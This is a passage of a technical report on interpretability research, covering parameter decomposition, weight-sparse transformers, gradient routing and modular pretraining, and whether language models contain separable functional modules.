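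The number of subcomponents in use was much more stable than the number of transcoder features in use, which matters for anyone trying to count submodules. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of subcomponents available to their method from half to four times the number in the main study. The method used 6,500 to 7,000 every time, counting those active at least once in a million tokens. Transcoders tend to split their features as the dictionary grows, and the number of features they used grew roughly in line with the number available.

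They also compared how well each method could replace all four MLP layers at once. For the same number of active units, their subcomponents increased prediction error less than transcoders did, under all three ways of counting units. But they had trained the subcomponents to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to copy each layer. When they trained both for the same goals, the subcomponents no longer had a clear advantage, though they still performed better when the test differed from the training goal.

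The subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. In an intruder test, a language model had to pick out the one passage in a group that did not activate a given unit. When the researchers ignored importance scores below 0.1, the model did about as well with subcomponents as with features from transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than with features from transcoders trained on the final output.

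### Attention that spans several heads

Attribution graphs freeze attention, so they don't show why a model attends to one token and not another. Parameter decomposition treats every weight matrix in the same way, including the ones that produce queries and keys. The score that determines how much token $i$ attends to token $j$ in head $h$ then becomes a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

$$\sum_{c,\,c'} (V_{Q,c} \cdot x_i)\,\big(U^h_{Q,c} \cdot R\, U^h_{K,c'}\big)\,(V_{K,c'} \cdot x_j)$$

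Here $Q$ and $K$ denote query and key subcomponents, and $R$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. The model's second layer uses 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, which makes 720 pairs, few enough for people to look through.

One of these pairs makes tokens attend to those just before them. Both subcomponents are important at nearly every token, and each has weights in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. Many researchers would call one of these heads a "previous token head", because it gives about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token. The experiment suggests that a mechanism shared among heads produces this behaviour, and that its effect is strongest in this head.

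The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at a different range in each head. A more specialised query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It pairs with one key subcomponent that responds to "it" and another that responds mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". The two pairs overlap in function, and the first often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. These mechanisms are understandable but not cleanly separated, so it is hard to say whether the two pairs should count as one part or two.

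### Two circuits built from subcomponents

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. To find out how, Bushnaq and colleagues learned new importance scores for the model's subcomponents, requiring only that this prediction be preserved under both random and adversarial removals. This left 150 subcomponents, and the two strongest paths through them were easy to follow. One path uses attention in the fourth layer to carry the information that "princess" is female to the next token. Removing a single subcomponent on this path from the full model changed its top prediction to "his". The other path starts from the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely.

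When they repeated the search without random or adversarial removals, only six subcomponents remained, and these belonged almost exactly to the same two paths. Running those six alone gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. The six also gave the right answer for "The lady lost". This circuit appears to pass a strict test of isolation, since the researchers removed all the other subcomponents rather than replacing them with averages.

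But the small circuit is not how the model makes the prediction. Under adversarial removals, its probability for "her" dropped below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the circuit of 150. The six subcomponents are enough to promote "her" but don't suppress the paths that favour other words. None of them is a query or key subcomponent, so when they run alone, attention presumably spreads evenly over the earlier tokens, whereas the full model has a mechanism for attending to the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that much circuit research has the same weakness, because it finds small circuits by removing everything else without looking for the worst combinations of removals. If they are right, a part's running correctly in isolation is weaker evidence than it seems, and Luczkow is right to ask for separate proof that the model uses the part.

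A similar search on "The prince lost" found 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 from the "princess" prompt at the same positions. The six-piece version of the "prince" circuit predicted "his" when run on the "princess" prompt. This suggests that the model uses male pronouns unless something contradicts them.

The second case is closer to what Luczkow has in mind, because closing a bracket is a simple, well-defined task. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. The adversarial search kept 158 subcomponents, most of which seem to specialise in closing brackets and similar symbols. The computation has recognisable steps:

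1. Attention in the second layer carries information about the opening bracket forward to "v", partly through the general mechanisms for recent tokens and text boundaries.
2. This information helps trigger a query in the third layer that looks specifically for an opening symbol.
3. MLP layers near the end use the result to favour an angle bracket over other closing symbols.

Removing the attention outputs in the third layer cut the probability of ">" to 0.02 and raised that of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279. The model still predicted a closing bracket but no longer favored the correct kind. Removing two MLP subcomponents near the end had a similar effect, cutting the probability of ">" to 0.046. These results fit the proposed steps well. But the circuit describes one prediction on one short string, and some of its subcomponents also do general work unrelated to brackets. Another seems to be active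 between some opening symbol and its closing partner, but the researchers could not identify the symbols. Nobody has yet shown that a fixed set of these subcomponents, running alone, would close brackets in ordinary text.

### Rewriting a subcomponent by hand

Because each subcomponent is part of the actual weights, researchers can change what it does by editing them directly. Bushnaq and colleagues chose one that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not on colons used for other purposes. They replaced the vector that it writes so that the model would complete emoticons with "o", a surprised face:

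$$W' = W - \Big(U_c + \alpha\, \frac{u_o}{\lVert u_o \rVert}\Big) V_c^\top$$

Here $u_o$ is the direction that raises the score of "o", and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because $V_c \cdot x$ is negative where emoticons begin.

The edit worked as intended, with some side effects on other text. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues made the same change by training small updates to the same matrix, a standard technique called LoRA. With only ten training examples, the trained update disturbed nearby tokens less than the hand edit did but disturbed the rest of the text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less than the hand edit did. The hand edit may be most useful where training examples are scarce. The researchers say they chose this task because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons.

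This resembles Luczkow's suggestion of editing a sorting part to sort in reverse, but is an easier test. The researchers kept the subcomponent's ability to detect the start of an emoticon and overwrote its output with a fixed answer, whereas reversing a sort would mean changing one step of a procedure and leaving the others intact.

### Decomposition in larger models

In September 2026, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, introduced a method that scales more easily, which they call activation-supported parameter decomposition. It also uses rank-one pieces, each with a read vector $v_c$ and a write vector $u_c$, but it ties each piece to one feature of the model's activations. A sparse encoder, much like that of a sparse autoencoder, finds the active features in the residual stream, and each active feature switches on its own piece. If $g_c$ is 1 when the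 feature is active and 0 otherwise, the pieces reconstruct the output of a matrix as

$$\hat{y} = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c \cdot x)\, u_c$$

Training minimises the difference between $\hat{y}$ and the matrix's true output $y$, along with the error in rebuilding the residual stream $r$ as $\hat{r}$ from the same features:

$$\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \lVert r - \hat{r} \rVert^2$$

The encoder allows an average of 32 active pieces per token. The training target is the matrix's own output, so training doesn't have to pass a signal back from the model's final output through every later layer. This makes the method practical in deep models.

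Cao and colleagues compared it with adversarial decomposition, which they retrained, on one matrix from each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, with 8 billion parameters. The intruder test is the same kind as before, and guessing would score 0.2. Overlap measures how often two pieces respond to the same tokens. For the edit test, they removed the pieces most closely linked to one feature and measured how much of the resulting change fell on that feature, compared with removing random pieces, so a score of 1 is no better than chance.

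| Model | Intruder test: new method | Adversarial | Overlap: new method | Adversarial | Edit test: new method | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 6.7 | 0.9 |

On the two larger models, the pieces found by the adversarial method scored barely above chance for interpretability. Ignoring low importance scores, as Bushnaq and colleagues do, raised the GPT-2 result from 0.37 to 0.53 but hardly helped on the other models. The method's developers might have tuned it better, but the results suggest that it would need substantial changes to work on larger models.

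The edit scores are low in absolute terms. On Qwen, even with the better method, only about 5 per cent of the total change fell on the target feature, and the rest fell on other features.

The new method also loses much of what made parameter decomposition attractive, because its training doesn't require the pieces to add up to the original weights, or require that researchers can remove unused pieces in any combination. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder for a single matrix is a special case of their formula, and their version of one scored 0.60 on the Qwen intruder test, slightly above the new method. When they added the two missing requirements to this transcoder one at a time, its score fell to 0.36 and 0.22. They still think that removal in any combination may be valuable, partly because it guards against splitting. Without these requirements, the interpretable pieces in Qwen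 may be parts of a good substitute for the matrix rather than parts of the matrix itself, the doubt that parameter decomposition was meant to remove.

Cao and colleagues also applied their method to all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small, using 442,368 pieces, and looked for the known circuit for indirect objects. In one head that helps steer attention away from the repeated name, they found a query piece for prepositions and a key piece that responds more strongly to a name's second appearance. Deleting the pair from the weights greatly reduced the head's attention to the repeated name. They also traced how pieces in earlier heads supply this head with information about repetition. This adds detail to the account by Wang and colleagues, which stopped at whole heads. But the analysis covers only one sentence, and some pieces are too broad. They found a piece for "a token after a name" but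 none for "the token after John". Several other pieces appeared to do the same thing, though only a few of them mattered, and Cao and colleagues suspect that this may be due to splitting.

### From subcomponents to submodules

A subcomponent is much too small to be a submodule. It belongs to a single matrix and can only measure its input along one direction and write a multiple of a fixed vector. A part that adds or sorts would need many subcomponents in several layers, with nonlinear steps in between. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore cluster subcomponents into larger units, which they call parameter components. Their procedure groups subcomponents that tend to be important together, with the aim of making the overall description of which ones the model uses as short as possible. In the bracket circuit, it joined one subcomponent from the second layer's attention with two from the third layer's.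 All three respond mainly to opening angle brackets.

The procedure groups subcomponents only if they are important at the same token, which is a serious limitation for algorithms that move information between tokens. To continue a repeated phrase, for example, a model matches a query at the current token with a key at an earlier one, and the two subcomponents involved may never be important at the same position. The procedure would put them in separate clusters even if each was useless without the other. It also has a setting that trades the number of clusters against their complexity, which Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune carefully. They rarely used the clusters, because single subcomponents were already fairly easy to interpret. Any count of submodules made this way would depend on that setting, even though the number of subcomponents is stable.

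Clustering after training also makes the adversarial test stricter than necessary. If two subcomponents belong to one mechanism, researchers would only want to remove them together, but the adversary can remove them separately. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a future version could form the clusters during training. They also want to replace their maps of influence with a full account of the computation. Like other attribution graphs, the maps for the pronoun and bracket circuits show how strongly one part affected another on a given prompt, but nobody can calculate the output from the maps alone.

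The model in the main study is far too weak to meet Luczkow's capability condition. A recent model with two or three billion parameters would probably meet it, but such a model is 30 to 45 times as large. Qwen-3-8B is capable enough, but Cao and colleagues decomposed only one of its roughly 250 weight matrices, and a single matrix cannot contain a whole algorithm.

Decomposing a whole model may be unnecessary. Bushnaq and colleagues propose applying their method only to text that involves a chosen task, which would recover fewer subcomponents but could take much less compute. In July 2026, Antoine Vigouroux and Lee Sharkey, who also worked on the adversarial method, published a paper on the targeted recovery of mechanisms from weights. In August, another team proposed a sparse decomposition of weights for extracting circuits, though Cao and colleagues consider such methods limited in interpretability.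 For a question about ten submodules, a targeted search makes more sense than a full inventory, provided the parts it finds still work on text outside the chosen sample.

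## Training models so that their circuits separate

The methods described so far try to separate circuits in models that weren't designed for it. Researchers can instead train a model in a way that makes its circuits easier to separate. Some researchers limit the number of connections a model can use and let it form its own circuits. Others decide in advance which part of the network will learn from which data.

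### Weight-sparse transformers

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, every MLP neuron connects to every dimension of the residual stream, so the model can spread one concept over many neurons and dimensions. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI discouraged this by training small transformers with nearly all their weights held at zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025).

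The researchers trained the models on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, though a zeroed weight could return if a later step made it large enough. Each model started dense, and the number of weights kept usually fell over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

To look for circuits, the team wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest set of nodes that could reach a target loss. A node here is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a single point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. These units are much finer than the whole heads in the indirect-object circuit. Each node has a mask $m_i$, which is 1 if the node stays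 and 0 if its average activation over the training text replaces it. A search then looks for the masks that minimise

$$L_{task} + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

so that every node kept has to earn its place. The same masks apply to every prompt and every token.

Gao and colleagues compared sparse and dense models that predicted code about equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse models' circuits had roughly one sixteenth as many connections as the dense models' circuits. When the team removed only the circuit from a sparse model, performance on the task collapsed, so the sparse models apparently had little backup. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, backup heads made up for most of the damage when researchers removed the name movers.

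### How a sparse model closes a quotation mark

A Python string that opens with a single or double quotation mark must close with the same kind. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections, and it is almost always right. It works on tokens that join a bracket to a quotation mark:

1. The opening token activates two neurons in the first MLP layer.
2. One neuron detects quotation marks. It writes a positive value to channel 985 of the residual stream for either kind of mark.
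3. The other neuron classifies them. It writes to channel 460, with a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
4. In layer 10, an attention head reads channel 985 as its key and channel 460 as its value.
5. At the last token, the head's query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark, where the key is large.
6. The head copies the value forward. A positive value favours a double closing mark and a negative value favours a single one.

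This circuit is closer to being isolated than the one for indirect objects, because everything outside it, including the other MLP neurons, is held at a fixed average. In the full model, though, its two neurons and two attention channels also do other work. They have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses only nine of them.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average passes a threshold. The average shrinks as the text gets longer. If each opening bracket counts as 1, two of them in 20 tokens give 0.1, but two in 200 tokens give only 0.01. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and the unpruned model did. Unmatched brackets in a comment caused the opposite mistake.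 This is good evidence that the model uses the circuit as described. The attack also worked on dense models of similar ability.

The team fully worked out only three circuits. It chose them because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The tasks are also easier than Luczkow's examples, although his terms set no minimum difficulty.

### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. If that ratio held for larger models, matching a dense model that cost $1 million to train would cost $100 million to $1 billion. Graphics processors are slow at picking out scattered numbers, though they multiply solid blocks of them quickly. The team thinks better software would help, but even purpose-built hardware could not close the gap. In *the difference between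 activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the developers calls the need to train a special model a downside they accept because it makes the circuits so clean.

For a model of fixed total size, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, partly because there are more possible places for the connections. But the team found it hard to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

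The existing models handle little besides Python, so they are far less capable than OPT-66B. Gao and colleagues hope to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, which is roughly the level Luczkow requires.

### When a small circuit misdescribes the model

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had clearly smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and a weaker, less consistent advantage on the third. But some of the circuits did not reflect what the full model was doing.

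In one task, the model completes sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", referring to the first person named. Drori pruned the model using only sentences in which the two people were of opposite gender. A circuit can get these right either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second, and the two strategies give different answers only when both people are of the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on same-gender sentences, so it must have been using the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different starting points. Many of the 77 runs that reached the target loss produced a circuit that was almost always wrong on same-gender sentences.

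He also searched for a circuit that outputs "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, which the model had no reason to learn. The pruning found one with about 30 nodes and over 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing the correct pronoun. Pruning can assemble a mechanism that the model never used because it has so many nodes to choose from.

Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training. He replaced removed activations with zeros because this gave smaller circuits, but he later suspected that using averages, as Gao and colleagues do, would have been more faithful. With averages, even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues' quotation and bracket circuits have better support than his, since they checked their descriptions with activation patching and, for brackets, predicted new errors. But they concede that their circuits would not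 fully pass a stricter test, in which each removed node can take any value it has on ordinary text. The 16-fold figure therefore shows that smaller circuits are sufficient for the tasks in sparse models, but it is less certain that the circuits these models actually use are smaller.

### Bridges to a dense model

Because sparse models are so expensive, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model alongside a set of bridges, one before each attention and MLP stage. At stage $i$, an encoder $f_i$ translates the dense model's residual stream $h_i^d$ into the sparse model's $h_i^s$, and a decoder $g_i$ translates back. One part of the loss penalises bad translations:

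$$\sum_i \text{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^d),\, h_i^s\big) + \text{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^s),\, h_i^d\big)$$

where NMSE is a normalised squared error. The rest of the bridge loss comes from hybrid runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other. Training penalises any difference between their predictions and those of the dense model.

A researcher can then change one node in the sparse model and carry the change across. If the node's activation is $a$ for a double quotation mark and $a'$ for a single one, the change to the dense model is

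$$s\,(a' - a)\,w$$

where $w$ is the vector that the bridge assigns to that node and $s$ is a strength between 0 and 1. In a four-layer dense model reading a string that opened with a double mark, this made a single closing mark much more likely. A similar edit, meant to make the model treat "return True" like "while True", raised the probability of a colon at the end of the line, but less sharply.

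These preliminary results show that the dense model holds a quotation-type variable that researchers can locate and control, but not that it computes the variable by the same steps as the sparse model. The circuit is in the sparse model, so with bridges, as with transcoders, researchers may have explained a substitute for the model they wanted to understand. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model on one narrow but important task, which would take much less compute than covering everything a large model does.

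### Can single weights be understood?

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether they could briefly describe when a single weight matters across all of a model's training text, not just for one task. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of two sparse and two dense models.

For each weight, they set it to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions, each a small program that answers yes or no at every token. To test a description $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where the program said yes, and measured how much of the damage this undid:

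$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{CE_f - CE_0}{CE_\varnothing - CE_0}$$

Here $CE_0$ is the cross-entropy of the intact model, $CE_\varnothing$ is its value with the weight removed everywhere, and $CE_f$ is its value with the weight restored where $f$ returns yes. They then restored the weight only where the program returned no to get a second figure, the inverse. A good description has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, and the pass mark was 0.75. They also rejected any program that returned yes for more than half of all tokens.

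For one weight in the OpenAI model, the program output "yes" at the words "import" and "from". Restoring the weight at those words undid all the damage, and restoring it everywhere else did not reduce the damage at all.

The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights whose descriptions passed on text that wasn't used to write them. The last column includes only weights that passed reliably across ten further samples.

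| Model | Training text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI sparse model | Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | Simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | Simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | General text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Of the weights whose removal did the most damage, up to 20 to 30 per cent passed in the sparse models and 0 to 3 per cent in the dense ones. The dense figure is based on few cases, because hardly any single weight in a dense model has a large effect. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share an architecture and a training text. The reliable rate is about six times as high in the sparse model as in the dense one. The absolute rates are less certain, because they varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions.

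The descriptions explain when a weight matters but not what it computes. Most refer to a particular token, sometimes with its neighbours, and none covers a condition that lasts over a longer stretch of text, such as being inside an open string. They can still add detail to a neuron's label. One neuron in the OpenAI model responds to numbers, and its nine input weights have separate descriptions for categories such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

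### Gradient routing

Researchers can also choose where a model learns something. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, did this by changing backpropagation. Normally, the gradient at a component $v$ adds up contributions from every later component $u$ that uses its output. Gradient routing multiplies each contribution by a number that depends on the training example:

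$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_u \alpha_{(v,u)}\, \frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. If an $\alpha$ is 0, the model learns nothing from the example through that path, but its predictions during training still use the whole network.

In a model with 303 million parameters, the team routed the token "California" to one dimension of the residual stream across 13 layers. That dimension also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. Adding a number to it made the model write about California. The team uses the term absorption for the way a region that has learned something useful from the routed data also helps with related data, which reduces the training pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

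The separation was less clean in a model with 700 million parameters. The team routed 20 virology-related tokens to a small group of neurons and then deleted the group. Loss rose by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on general text, so the model had been using the group for much more than virology. After a little retraining on both kinds of text, the increases fell to 0.18 on the biology text and 0.03 on general text.

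*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reduced such damage by switching off the reserved part whenever the model trained on text known to be general, so that the model learned to work without it. Removing knowledge of biology this way from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6 per cent. Restoring the knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens of further training, compared with 13 million after a standard method of removing knowledge from a finished model.

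Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added a small extra MLP to each layer for each chosen subject. With $m_i$ set to 1 or 0 to switch module $i$ on or off, a layer's output is

$$h_{out} = \sum_i m_i\, E_i(h_{in})$$

The first module is a large core that always stays on. A model with 800 million parameters had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching one off left the model about as weak in that subject as if it had never been trained on the subject, and switching several on together did no harm. The approach worked in models of up to 5 billion parameters. In small models trained on children's stories, it separated as many as 20 topics.

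Twenty modules would be more than enough for the fifth condition, but these are not submodules in Luczkow's sense, because each holds a body of knowledge, such as virology, rather than a procedure. They also depend on the core for grammar and general knowledge. Roland and colleagues tested an older design without a shared core. It did badly when some subjects had little data, because every module had to learn basic language separately. A module that can run alone therefore has to duplicate much of what the others contain.

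Cloud and colleagues came closer with a network that learned to walk to a diamond or a ghost in a toy game on a five-by-five grid. They routed each behaviour to its own small network, and the diamond network alone could then steer the player to the diamond. It was a separate component with an understandable task, though not in a language model.

### Do mixture-of-experts models specialise by algorithm?

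In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router sends each token to a few of them. If the experts specialised by algorithm, much of the search for submodules would already be done.

There is little sign that individual experts in mixture-of-experts models carry out specific algorithms. Roland and colleagues cite one earlier study in which the tokens for a given task went mostly to a few experts, so that researchers could fine-tune only those, but this doesn't show that any of those experts carries out an algorithm. They cite another study as evidence that learned routers don't reliably separate subjects.

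The mixture-of-experts architecture makes specialisation by token type more likely. The router selects experts separately for each token, and an expert, like any MLP, processes only one token's vector at a time. Attention may already have added information from other tokens to that vector, so an expert could perform one step of a calculation. But it could not sort a list without attention heads, which the experts in a layer share.

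Developers can also assign experts a purpose. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move hazardous knowledge into removable experts. Training on hazardous text updates only those experts and the routers. During training on general text, the routers cannot send text to the removable experts, so the original experts learn to work without them and should gradually lose their own hazardous knowledge.

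### Whether built-in modularity counts

The terms on Manifold refer to "an LLM" and don't restrict its training. On a literal reading, a weight-sparse model qualifies if it is capable enough. Sparse training also doesn't specify which circuits form. Nobody at OpenAI designed the quotation detector, and the researchers had to find it and work out what it did.

The case against counting such models is that Luczkow asks whether researchers can "examine" a model and "identify" what is inside, and there is nothing to discover if a developer put a part there on purpose. If such parts counted, someone could attach ten small networks for ten tasks to any language model and settle the question without learning anything about how language models work. The market's title also refers to LLMs in general, and findings from a model that costs 100 times as much as its rivals may not apply to the ones people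 use.

The first argument seems stronger for weight-sparse models, and the second for gradient routing. A capable sparse model with ten circuits like the one for quotation marks would probably count, but ten subject modules probably wouldn't, even if they didn't depend on the core.

Routing arithmetic examples to a reserved module would be a harder case. The developers would choose where the model learns to add, but not how. If the module could add numbers on its own, and editing it changed the model's sums in the expected way, it would meet the first three conditions as Luczkow wrote them. The gradient-routing experiments described here used topics, languages and movements in a game, so they don't show whether an algorithm would separate as well.

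## Whether a model's components fall into separate functional groups

Researchers can use gradient routing and similar methods to create separate parts in a language model, but such parts might also form during ordinary training. If a model's components fall into groups with different functions, researchers would know where one submodule ends and the next begins. Several teams have looked for such groups, though they don't all define "modular" the same way.

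### Three meanings of modularity

In network science, modularity is a property of a graph, a set of nodes joined by connections. Given a way of dividing the nodes into groups, the standard measure compares the connections inside the groups with the number expected by chance:

$$Q = \sum_c \left[ \frac{L_c}{m} - \left( \frac{d_c}{2m} \right)^2 \right]$$

Here $m$ is the number of connections in the graph, $L_c$ is the number inside group $c$, and $d_c$ is the number of connection ends attached to the group's nodes. The first term is the share of all connections that lie inside the group. The second is what that share would be, on average, if the graph were rewired at random with each node keeping the same number of connections.

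Suppose six nodes form two triangles, and one more connection joins the triangles, for a total of seven connections. Each triangle has three internal connections and seven of the 14 connection ends, so treating the triangles as the two groups gives $Q = 2\,(3/7 - 1/4)$, or about 0.36. If one node from each triangle swaps groups, and neither node is on the joining connection, each group has only one internal connection and $Q$ falls to about −0.21. Putting all six nodes in one group gives a $Q$ of exactly 0.

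Every component in a transformer connects to every later one, so counting connections reveals little. Researchers have to weight each connection, for example by how much one component affects the other.

A high $Q$ supports only one of three claims that people make when they call a network modular:

- Dense wiring: the components in a group are more strongly connected to one another than to the rest of the network.
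- Joint activity: the components in a group tend to be active on the same inputs.
- Exclusive function: the network needs the components in a group for one function and no other.

Components can be active together, affect one another strongly, or serve the same task, and none of these implies the others. Two neurons that detect French will be active together even if neither affects the other. A strongly connected group of attention heads that copies items from the prompt could serve many different tasks.

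Dense wiring would help meet Luczkow's isolation condition, because a part that takes few inputs from elsewhere is easier to run alone. Joint activity alone meets none of his conditions. He doesn't require a part to have only one function, so a part that sorts lists could do other things too, but parts with separate functions would be much easier to count.

### Modularity scores for circuits in large models

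In the preprint *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) report modularity scores for circuits in models of up to 70 billion parameters. They use transcoder features as the nodes, weight the connections by influence, and cluster the features. They then use a neural network to predict which clusters belong to the circuit for a task, and check the result with ablations. The scores were 0.69 to 0.78 for recalling facts, 0.65 to 0.72 for working out what a word refers to, and 0.55 to 0.61 for choosing a sensible continuation of a passage.

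Uddin and colleagues define modularity as the connection weight within groups divided by the weight between groups, so these scores are not values of $Q$. Even the best score, 0.78, means that only 44 per cent of the weight lies within groups. That could still be far above chance, since a random division into ten equal groups would put about a tenth of the weight within them. But the team reports neither the number of groups nor a comparison with random grouping, which the second term of $Q$ provides.

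The method has other weaknesses, most of which the team acknowledges. It leaves out attention, which is central to working out what a word refers to, and the transcoders miss 15 to 20 per cent of the variance in the model's activations. The validation is partly circular because its ablations assume the circuit is complete. The team leaves confidence intervals across runs to future work.

Some of the results are also hard to believe. For addition modulo 113, the team reports wave patterns at frequencies corresponding to the divisors of 113, but 113 is prime, so its only divisors are 1 and itself. The team also reports that an exhaustive search of GPT-2 small finished in four hours, yet the team says such a search takes on the order of $2^n$ steps for $n$ nodes, and its dictionary for this model has 6,144 features. Unless another team reproduces the scores, they are not useful evidence about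 how modular large models are.

### Neurons that are active together

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that are active together in three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They ran each model on 7,000 prompts drawn equally from seven categories, such as coding, mathematics, translation and writing. For every MLP neuron $i$ and prompt $j$, they averaged the size of the neuron's activation over the prompt's tokens. They then rescaled this average so that $A_{ij}$ is the number of standard deviations above or below the neuron's usual level.

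The method divides the neurons and the prompts into $K$ groups at the same time. Each group pairs a set of neurons $U_k$ with a set of prompts $S_k$, and a good division is one in which neurons are unusually active on the prompts in their own group. The first part of the objective is the average of $A_{ij}$ over all such pairs:

$$\xi = \frac{\sum_k \sum_{i \in U_k,\, j \in S_k} A_{ij}}{\sum_k |U_k|\,|S_k|}$$

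On its own, this tends to produce one huge group and several tiny ones. Yu and colleagues therefore multiply it by a balance score,

$$B = \frac{K}{\sum_k \dfrac{1}{|U_k|\,|S_k|}}$$

which is low if any group is very small. With 100 neurons and 100 prompts, for example, two equal groups give a balance score of 2,500. If one group has 99 of each and the other has one of each, the score is about 2.

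The search starts from an ordinary clustering. It moves each neuron in turn to the group that raises $\xi B$ the most, does the same for each prompt, and repeats both steps until nothing moves.

To name the groups, the team gave another language model the prompts that activated each one most strongly and asked what they had in common. These are some of the groups in Qwen2.5-3B:

| Number of groups | Examples |
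|---|---|
| 5 | Role-playing; information retrieval; non-English; writing; maths and code |
| 10 | Algorithmic programming; mathematics and physics; writing; role-playing; translation and linguistics |
| 20 | Code analysis and debugging; software and system programming; creative writing; formal writing; professional writing |

As the number of groups rises, broad groups split into narrower ones. For example, the "writing" group found with 10 groups splits into creative, formal and professional writing when there are 20. The groups' neurons are also concentrated in different layers, with algorithmic programming peaking at layer 23 of 36 and information retrieval in the first few layers.

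With 10 groups, a neuron in the 3-billion-parameter model was on average 0.78 standard deviations more active than usual on prompts in its own group. A simple classifier that used only the average activity of each group identified a new prompt's category about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy rose to about 81 per cent with 20 groups, but it reached almost 79 per cent with groups from standard clustering methods, so the new objective adds little on this test.

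The groups do not overlap because Yu and colleagues assign every neuron to exactly one group. They do this to simplify the problem, and they say that neurons may also take part in other functions. Earlier researchers who did not impose this rule found sets of neurons that overlapped considerably. Yu and colleagues did not remove a group to see what the model could no longer do, so they have not shown that the model needs the "programming" neurons for programming or can write essays without them.

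### Why a topic is not an algorithm

Even if such a test succeeded, "programming" and "formal writing" would not be the kind of tasks Luczkow has in mind. These labels describe the text on which the neurons are active, not what the neurons compute. Writing a program involves many procedures, such as closing brackets, tracking variable names and counting levels of indentation, and most of them also occur outside programming. A model closes brackets in essays too, and it may have to add numbers in a recipe, a tax question or a piece of code.

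A method that groups neurons by topic would therefore tend to break up an algorithm that serves several topics. It would put each neuron in an adder into the group for the topic that activates it most, along with thousands of neurons that do other things. Averaging over a whole prompt makes this worse, because a procedure that runs at only one token, such as an equals sign, hardly affects the average.

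Some groups may reflect a prompt's form more than its subject. In one example with five groups, the language model that wrote the labels described one group's prompts as short and direct.

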